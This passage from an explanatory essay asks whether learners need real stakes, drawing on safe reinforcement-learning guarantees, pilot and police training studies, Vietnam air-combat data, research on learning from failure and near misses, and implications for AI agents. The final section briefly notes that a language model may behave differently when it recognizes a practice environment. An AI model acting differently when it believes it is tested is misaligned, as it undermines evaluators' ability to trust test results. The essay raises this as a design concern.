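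These results are encouraging, but staying within the limit is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In the second race car experiment, the cost was the energy the car lost in collisions with the obstacle, so a car could bump into a tire and still count as safe. The limits also apply to average cost, so a single run can exceed the limit while the average stays below it. The real car also made few runs, and even if none of five training runs exceeded the limit, the true share could be as high as 45%.

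The safety proofs depend on conditions that are hard to check on a real machine. SOOPER's cautious policy has to be safe in reality, so if it comes from a simulator, someone must know how wrong the simulator could be. The method with many models needs at least one to be close to the truth. If a randomly drawn model has a one in ten chance of being close in each of six respects, only one in a million will be close in all six, and a 95% chance of including one would require about three million models. The researchers found that far fewer were enough in practice, and on the car they used a set of neural networks that the proof doesn't cover.

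Both methods also need someone to put the car back at the start after each attempt. The budget limits the harm done during these attempts, but neither method yet handles a single long run in which a mistake cannot be undone.

### How many things the learner has to notice

The guarantees for abstaining and for asking a mentor both rely on distance from familiar situations, so they weaken quickly as the number of relevant features grows. A few measurements cover the range of one feature, such as friction, well, but with ten features almost every new situation is far from all the earlier ones. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the trend means much.

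| Number of features | Extra rounds needed to halve average regret when abstaining | Share of steps with a question to the mentor, after a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times as many | 10% |
| 2 | 16 times as many | 25% |
| 5 | 128 times as many | 53% |
| 10 | 4,096 times as many | 72% |
| 20 | About 4 million times as many | 84% |

With ten features, the mentor would still be answering questions on a tenth of the steps after 10⁴² steps. These guarantees cover the worst case, and an agent on an ordinary task could need far less help. The race car in Vignola and colleagues' experiment learned from 45 numbers at a time, but there was no proof that it would stay safe.

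Engineers could try to describe each situation with only the few features that matter, but they would have to know which features those are. If the delivery robot compares staircases only by slope and friction, it can't distinguish the staircase with the sleeping dog from an empty one that is equally steep and slippery, so it won't ask about the dog.

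## Skills that seem to need real consequences

If a robot can't detect a sleeping dog, its engineers may not learn that this matters until the robot trips over one. Many pilots, surgeons and soldiers think people also learn some things only when a mistake would have real consequences. Their usual examples are keeping control in an emergency, winning a fight, judging an uncertain situation, and handling people who have something to lose.

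Real consequences might matter because they give learners information that practice doesn't, or because they put learners under pressure. They also remove people who do badly, as with New York's heart surgeons, which can lead us to overestimate how much the people who remain learned from experience. A trainer can add the missing information to a simulator and imitate some kinds of pressure.

### Emergencies that nobody announced

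Airline pilots regularly rehearse engine failures and stalls, but Inside Science reports that they can often guess what is about to happen because the sessions follow a pattern. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a study, published by Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams in 2013, that tested how well pilots use skills learned this way when an emergency is unexpected. The researchers put 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gave them emergencies they had all practiced, including a stall and an engine failure on takeoff. Nearly all the pilots responded well and in much the same way when an emergency came in the form they knew from training, but their responses were worse and varied a great deal when it came unannounced.

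Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) found that airline pilots followed the stall recovery procedure less well when a stall surprised them than when they expected it. According to PsyPost (2018), one pilot said he'd had a different "mental image" of the task ahead and had to change it quickly.

Nobody was in danger in either experiment, so fear of dying can't explain the difference. The pilots knew the right response, but they had little practice working out which emergency they were in. If that was the problem, a less predictable simulator session should help.

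In Landman (2018), one group of pilots knew beforehand what control problems they would face, while the other had to work them out as they happened. PsyPost reports that the pilots with unpredictable training used throttle and airspeed more effectively in a later surprise scenario. The groups did not differ significantly in the control tests, so the benefit may be specific to surprises. *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance*, which seems to describe the same experiment, mentions only 21 pilots and half an hour of flying in each course, so the trial was small, but the training also took little time.

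The surprise test also took place in a simulator, so it can't show how the pilots would cope with real danger. Shortly before publishing the results, Landman said it was still unclear whether pilots need to train under stress and, if so, how much.

Some of the better evidence on stress comes from police officers. In 2008, Raôul Oudejans reported an experiment with 17 officers. At first, they shot less accurately at an opponent who fired back with soap cartridges than at a cardboard target. Some then practiced for three sessions against such an opponent, and the others practiced on cardboard. Afterward, the first group shot about as well under fire as without it, while the cardboard group still shot less accurately under fire. In a follow-up with 27 officers, the benefit lasted at least four months.

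Pressure seems to be part of what ordinary practice lacks, but it needn't be deadly. The sting of soap cartridges was enough to make a difference. However, both groups took a test that closely resembled one group's training, and a real gunfight is far more frightening than the training or the test.

### Mock combat and the war over Vietnam

Air combat is the most famous case in which realistic practice seemed to save lives in a real fight. Between 1965 and 1968, American forces shot down 118 North Vietnamese MiG fighters and lost 55 aircraft in air combat (Angevine, 2020, *Adapting to Disruption*). The ratio, about 2.1 to 1, was far worse than in the Korean War. Navy investigators led by Captain Frank Ault blamed several things, including missiles that didn't work and crews who had hardly trained for dogfights.

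In late 1968 the Navy set up its Fighter Weapons School, better known as Topgun. Students flew real jets in mock fights against aircraft that resembled MiGs in size and performance, and their instructors had fought over Vietnam. More than 200 naval aviators had taken the course by mid-1972. The Air Force also knew that its training was poor, but didn't change it in time to affect the war. Its pilots trained only against aircraft like their own, with strict limits on maneuvering.

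A halt in the bombing from 1968 to 1972 separates the results before and after:

| Period | Navy: MiGs shot down and aircraft lost | Air Force: MiGs shot down and aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|
| End of the first campaign (Navy to October 1968, Air Force to March 1968) | 9 and 6 (1.5 to 1) | 27 and 24 (1.1 to 1) |
| January 1972 to January 1973 | 24 and 2 (12 to 1) | 48 and 24 (2 to 1) |

The Navy's ratio rose eightfold, while the Air Force's nearly doubled. According to *Realistic Training Fades As Key to Future Forces* (2008), the military analyst Barry Watts considers the Navy's two periods about as close to a controlled experiment as real combat allows.

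The numbers are small, though. If nothing had changed between the periods, an improvement at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in 50. But the Navy scored eight of its 24 victories on May 10, 1972, and without that day, that probability rises to about one in 16.

Other differences between the Navy and the Air Force could also explain their results. By 1972 the Navy had a much better heat-seeking missile, which hit with 46% of its shots, compared with 13% (four of 31) for the Air Force's newest equivalent. Navy pilots returned to the war for several tours, while the Air Force sent its pilots home after a year or 100 missions. By June 1968, Air Force pilots' average experience in their type of aircraft had fallen from more than 500 hours to 240.

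William Sayers, a former Air Force officer, argues in HistoryNet that the main difference between Navy and Air Force fighters was how much warning they got. Navy fighters attacked from the sea, where radar ships could warn them of approaching MiGs. Air Force fighters came overland from Thailand with patchy radar cover, and MiGs often caught them from behind. Over the whole war, the crews of 81% of the American aircraft lost in air combat noticed the attack too late or not at all.

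In August 1972, the Air Force opened a control center that combined radar with intercepted radio messages to warn its pilots about MiGs. After that, its fighters on patrol against MiGs shot down 15 and lost one. The Air Force had no Topgun, yet its fighters did as well as the Navy's. This is strong evidence that warning mattered, but training may have mattered too. Air Force crews told interviewers after the war that the Navy's training was the main reason for its success, and Navy pilots reported that real MiGs were like Topgun opponents but not half as good.

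Realistic practice probably helped, though nobody knows how much of the eightfold improvement came from it. It mostly gave crews information, because they learned how a smaller, more agile aircraft fights before they faced one in combat. Some of that information came from instructors who had learned it in combat, when Americans were losing one aircraft for every two they shot down.

Mock combat in real jets also causes accidents. The Air Force had good reason to restrict it, having lost 824 aircraft in 1951, and an emphasis on safety helped cut annual losses to 262 by 1965. But pilots who had less of this practice may have been in more danger over Vietnam.

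### Aces and survivors

In data from the Second World War and Korea, new fighter pilots had a less than even chance of winning their first decisive fight (one in which somebody is shot down), while pilots with five victories won their next one 95% of the time. This gives fighter pilots another reason to think that only combat makes a good pilot, but the analyst H. K. Weiss, who studied the data, thought that aces had innate ability and that combat removed the pilots who lacked it.

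Selection could produce this pattern without any learning. Suppose half of all new pilots win 95% of their fights, the other half win 5%, and nobody improves. New pilots would win half of their first fights. After five fights, nearly all the undefeated pilots would belong to the stronger half, so the undefeated pilots would win about 95% of their next fights.

Based on the results of Topgun and similar schools, the Defense Science Board's *Training Superiority & Training Surprise* (2001) rejects Weiss's view and concludes that pilots can reach the level of an ace "without bloodshed". The Vietnam figures don't fully support that conclusion, because missiles and radar also improved, but the board cites a cleaner measurement as well. In a review of 241 practice bombing runs, 14 hours of advanced flying cut the average miss distance by a factor of 3.3. All the pilots were already qualified and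 nobody shot at them, so selection by combat and fear of death can't explain the improvement.

The improvement was gone 45 days later. People may therefore need to repeat practice without consequences shortly before they use the skill, and the board recommended putting simulators on aircraft carriers for this purpose.

### When experience teaches judgment

Doctors, fire commanders and investors often say that their judgment came from years of making decisions with real consequences. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein disagreed for years about how far to trust such judgment. Kahneman had long studied its errors, and Klein had studied experts who made good decisions in seconds. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concludes that an intuitive judgment is likely to be good only if the situation is regular enough to predict and the person has had a proper chance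 to learn its regularities. A person's confidence isn't a reliable sign that either condition is met.

Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. A commander who sees many fires finds out within minutes whether each one behaved as expected. Klein describes a lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like a small kitchen fire. The room was hotter and quieter than he would expect from such a fire, so he ordered everyone out. The fire was actually in the basement, and the floor collapsed soon after they left.

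Chess meets the conditions even better, and Collins, in *Expertise*, lists both chess and firefighting as domains where experts recognize patterns well. Chess masters develop expert judgment even though a mistake loses them only a game, so such judgment doesn't require serious stakes.

Picking stocks has serious consequences, but people seem to learn very little from doing it. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes the records of 25 investment advisers over eight years at a firm that paid bonuses for good results. He compared their rankings in every pair of years, and the average correlation was 0.01. An adviser who did well one year was no more likely than the others to do well in another.

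The advisers couldn't learn from results like these because luck affected them too much. Suppose an adviser has a method that earns an extra percentage point a year, while luck typically moves a year's result by 10 points. Luck moves the average over n years by about 10/√n points. After 25 years that is still 2 points, twice the benefit of the method. Getting it down to half a point would take 400 years. Larger bonuses would make the adviser try harder without making the results any clearer.

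Clear results can also be misleading. In *Educating Intuition* (2001), the psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguishes "kind" settings, where feedback is reliable, from "wicked" ones, where it misleads. His best example is an early 20th-century doctor who was famous for identifying typhoid before patients had symptoms. The doctor felt patients' tongues, going from bed to bed without washing his hands. Many of the patients he picked out did develop typhoid, because he was infecting them. Even though lives were at stake, each death made him more confident in his diagnoses.

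Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus that expertise of this sort appears only under specifiable conditions. For most kinds of judgment, then, the benefit of live practice is the information it supplies, which is often late or incomplete. Safe practice can sometimes supply better information. A radiologist who reads a scan today may not learn for two years whether a shadow was cancer, and may never learn about a cancer that went unnoticed. With a few hundred old scans whose outcomes are known, the same radiologist could get an answer every minute. Someone had to wait for those outcomes once, but the scans can then be reused. A simulator can also be a wicked setting if its designers misunderstand the task, as happened with American Airlines' wake exercise.

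### Whose failure teaches

People may still learn lessons from real failure that they don't learn from success. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (2013), KC, Staats and Gino looked for such lessons in 6,516 heart bypass operations that 71 Massachusetts surgeons performed over ten years, using a new technique that keeps the heart beating. They counted a patient's death in hospital as a failure. They adjusted for each patient's age and illnesses, and for lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals.

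Surgeons' own failures didn't seem to improve their later results. Each earlier death among a surgeon's patients was associated with about 19% higher odds that the next patient would die, and each earlier success with about 0.7% lower odds. Each death among the patients of colleagues in the same hospital was associated with about 3.5% lower odds, though this result was only marginally significant, and colleagues' successes made no detectable difference.

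KC and colleagues attribute this to how people assign blame. Surgeons who lose a patient may blame bad luck or the patient's illness and so see nothing to correct, but when a colleague loses one, they are more likely to suspect a mistake and look for it. This explanation is plausible, but the study measured deaths, not what surgeons thought about them. It also relied on incomplete hospital records. A surgeon who began accepting sicker patients, in ways the records missed, would have a run of deaths without having learned anything wrong.

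Organizations that launch rockets seem to retain more of what they learn from failure than from success. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) studied more than 4,600 orbital launches between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, reports that organizations that had failed before were less likely to fail again, and that a year later they retained 89% of what they had learned from failures and 34% of what they had learned from successes.

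A company and a surgeon might well learn differently. After a failed launch, engineers investigate for months, and no single person has to admit causing it. But studies of this kind also have a statistical problem, which *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* explains. They usually predict each result from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. The paper applied that method to 1,000 random results, each with a 1% chance of failure, so there was nothing to learn from them. Over 1,000 repetitions, the method found a statistically significant effect about half the time, rather than the roughly 5% expected by chance. New failures appeared to become less likely with each past failure and more likely with each past success.

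Each stretch between two failures consists of successes followed by one failure. Among results with the same number of earlier failures, the failure therefore always comes last, when the count of successes is highest. As a result, past successes appear to cause failure in the method's estimates, and past failures must then appear to prevent it for the totals to come out right.

This error favors Madsen and Desai's conclusion, so their result is weaker evidence than it looks, though their more elaborate analysis may have avoided some of the problem. The error works against the finding that surgeons' past failures with their own patients were associated with more deaths, so that finding must have another cause, whether the one KC and colleagues propose or something missing from the records.

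*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* then used a more reliable method to study more than 111,000 American liver transplants. It tested whether a death within a day of one transplant made such a death less likely after the same hospital's next transplant. The risk was instead 0.7 percentage points higher after a death, on a base of about 1%, perhaps because the same tired team or faulty equipment was involved both times. The data identify hospitals rather than surgeons, so individual surgeons may have learned something without it showing in the hospital's results.

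People may also learn from a few failures and then stop. A more recent study of heart surgeons, described by Carnegie Mellon University, found that past a certain threshold they no longer learn from their own failures. Surgeons with a higher perceived ability to learn reach it later. Neuroscience News' *Do We Really Learn From Failure?* reports the researchers' point that patients' deaths probably stir stronger emotions than failures in most other jobs. If so, severe consequences can hinder learning. None of this evidence suggests that the learner has to be the one who fails.

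### Learning from near misses

Harmful failures are often unnecessary for learning, because the same mistake has already happened without doing harm. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction and descended too early, narrowly missing high ground. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines didn't hear about it. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard.

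The near miss contained nearly all the information that the crash did. In 1976 the FAA and NASA started the Aviation Safety Reporting System so that such warnings would reach everyone. Pilots and controllers send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names and publishes the lessons. Someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The system reduces the threat of punishment deliberately, because people who fear losing their license tend not to report mistakes.

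NASA has shown how easily an organization can ignore a near miss. In 2002, the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of insulating foam during launch and returned safely. NASA did little about it. A few months later, foam broke off during Columbia's launch and damaged its wing, and seven astronauts died on the way home. After the Columbia accident, investigators went through 30,000 documents and interviewed more than 200 people. Madsen and Desai found that launch organizations in general learned poorly from small failures. Morgan reports in *Learning From Failed Attempts* that Madsen advises companies to draw more of their lessons from such failures.

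People can mistake a lucky escape for a success. In an experiment that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, people judged the manager of a spacecraft project almost as favorably when luck had saved the mission as when nothing had gone wrong. They had the information about the near miss, but without a disaster they gave it little weight. Real harm does seem to motivate people to investigate. An organization can also require investigations by rule, for instance by investigating every loss of foam from a space shuttle as if it had destroyed the shuttle.

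Reports of mistakes cover only those that someone noticed and chose to describe, so they can't show how often a mistake happens.

### People with something to lose

There is much less evidence about dealing with people whose interests are really at stake, such as a patient hearing that a cancer has spread or an employee about to lose a job. Trainees usually practice these conversations with actors, who can cry or shout convincingly but are not affected by the news themselves.

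One large trial suggests that skill at talking with actors may not carry over to real patients. J. Randall Curtis and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 472 American trainee doctors and nurse practitioners to the usual education or to an eight-session course that included practice with actors. Similar courses had clearly improved trainees' conversations with actors. But when seriously ill patients rated the trainees, the two groups scored about the same. Patients whose trainees had taken the course reported slightly more symptoms of depression than the other group's patients.

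The patients may have rated conversations too generously to distinguish a good one from an average one, and an honest talk about dying can make someone sadder without being a mistake. The trial also doesn't show that the trainees would have learned better from real stakes. Both groups saw real patients throughout, and the comparison group still did no better than the group with extra practice.

Practice with actors probably falls short mainly because it leaves out information about how real people react. A frightened patient may say "I understand" just to end the conversation, and an employee may hide how angry they are until they have spoken to a lawyer. An actor works from a script, so the trainee meets only the reactions its writer expected. The lack of pressure may matter too, since it is hard to stay calm and kind when a bad sentence could hurt a real person.

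### Which reasons apply to AI agents

An AI agent may have nothing like fear, and its training doesn't require it. A score of minus 1,000 has the same effect on the agent's policy whether the disaster was simulated or real. So the argument that learners need real pressure mostly fails for AI agents. However, if a language model behaves differently when it recognizes a practice environment, the simulated consequences must at least look real.

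Surprise is a problem for agents for much the same reason as for pilots, and varying the practice is the obvious remedy for both.

Poor feedback is a problem for programs too. A program has no pride that would lead it to blame a death on bad luck, but it still has to work out which of its actions caused a result. An agent that gives investment advice would face the same 400-year wait as a human adviser if it could learn only from its own results. Running many copies would shorten the wait only if their results were independent, which they wouldn't be if every copy bought the same shares.

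Real experience is hardest to replace when it provides information that no simulation or record yet contains. After heavy losses in 1967, North Vietnamese pilots switched from dogfights to single high-speed passes from behind. A simulator built that spring would not have included the new tactic because the pilots hadn't adopted it yet. Fraudsters will similarly look for whatever a payments agent's practice left out. Simulated customers can be too polite and records too narrow, but even perfect copies of today's customers and criminals would go out of date.

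Agents have an advantage in collecting information about near misses. A pilot has to volunteer a report, while an agent's software can log every action. If 10,000 copies of an agent each take 100 actions a day, and a fault appears once in a million actions, their developers can expect to see it about once a day. One person working at the same rate would encounter it about once in 27 years. Developers can then correct every copy at once, so a single mild failure might be enough to teach them all. But every copy has the fault until someone notices it, and the first failure may be serious.
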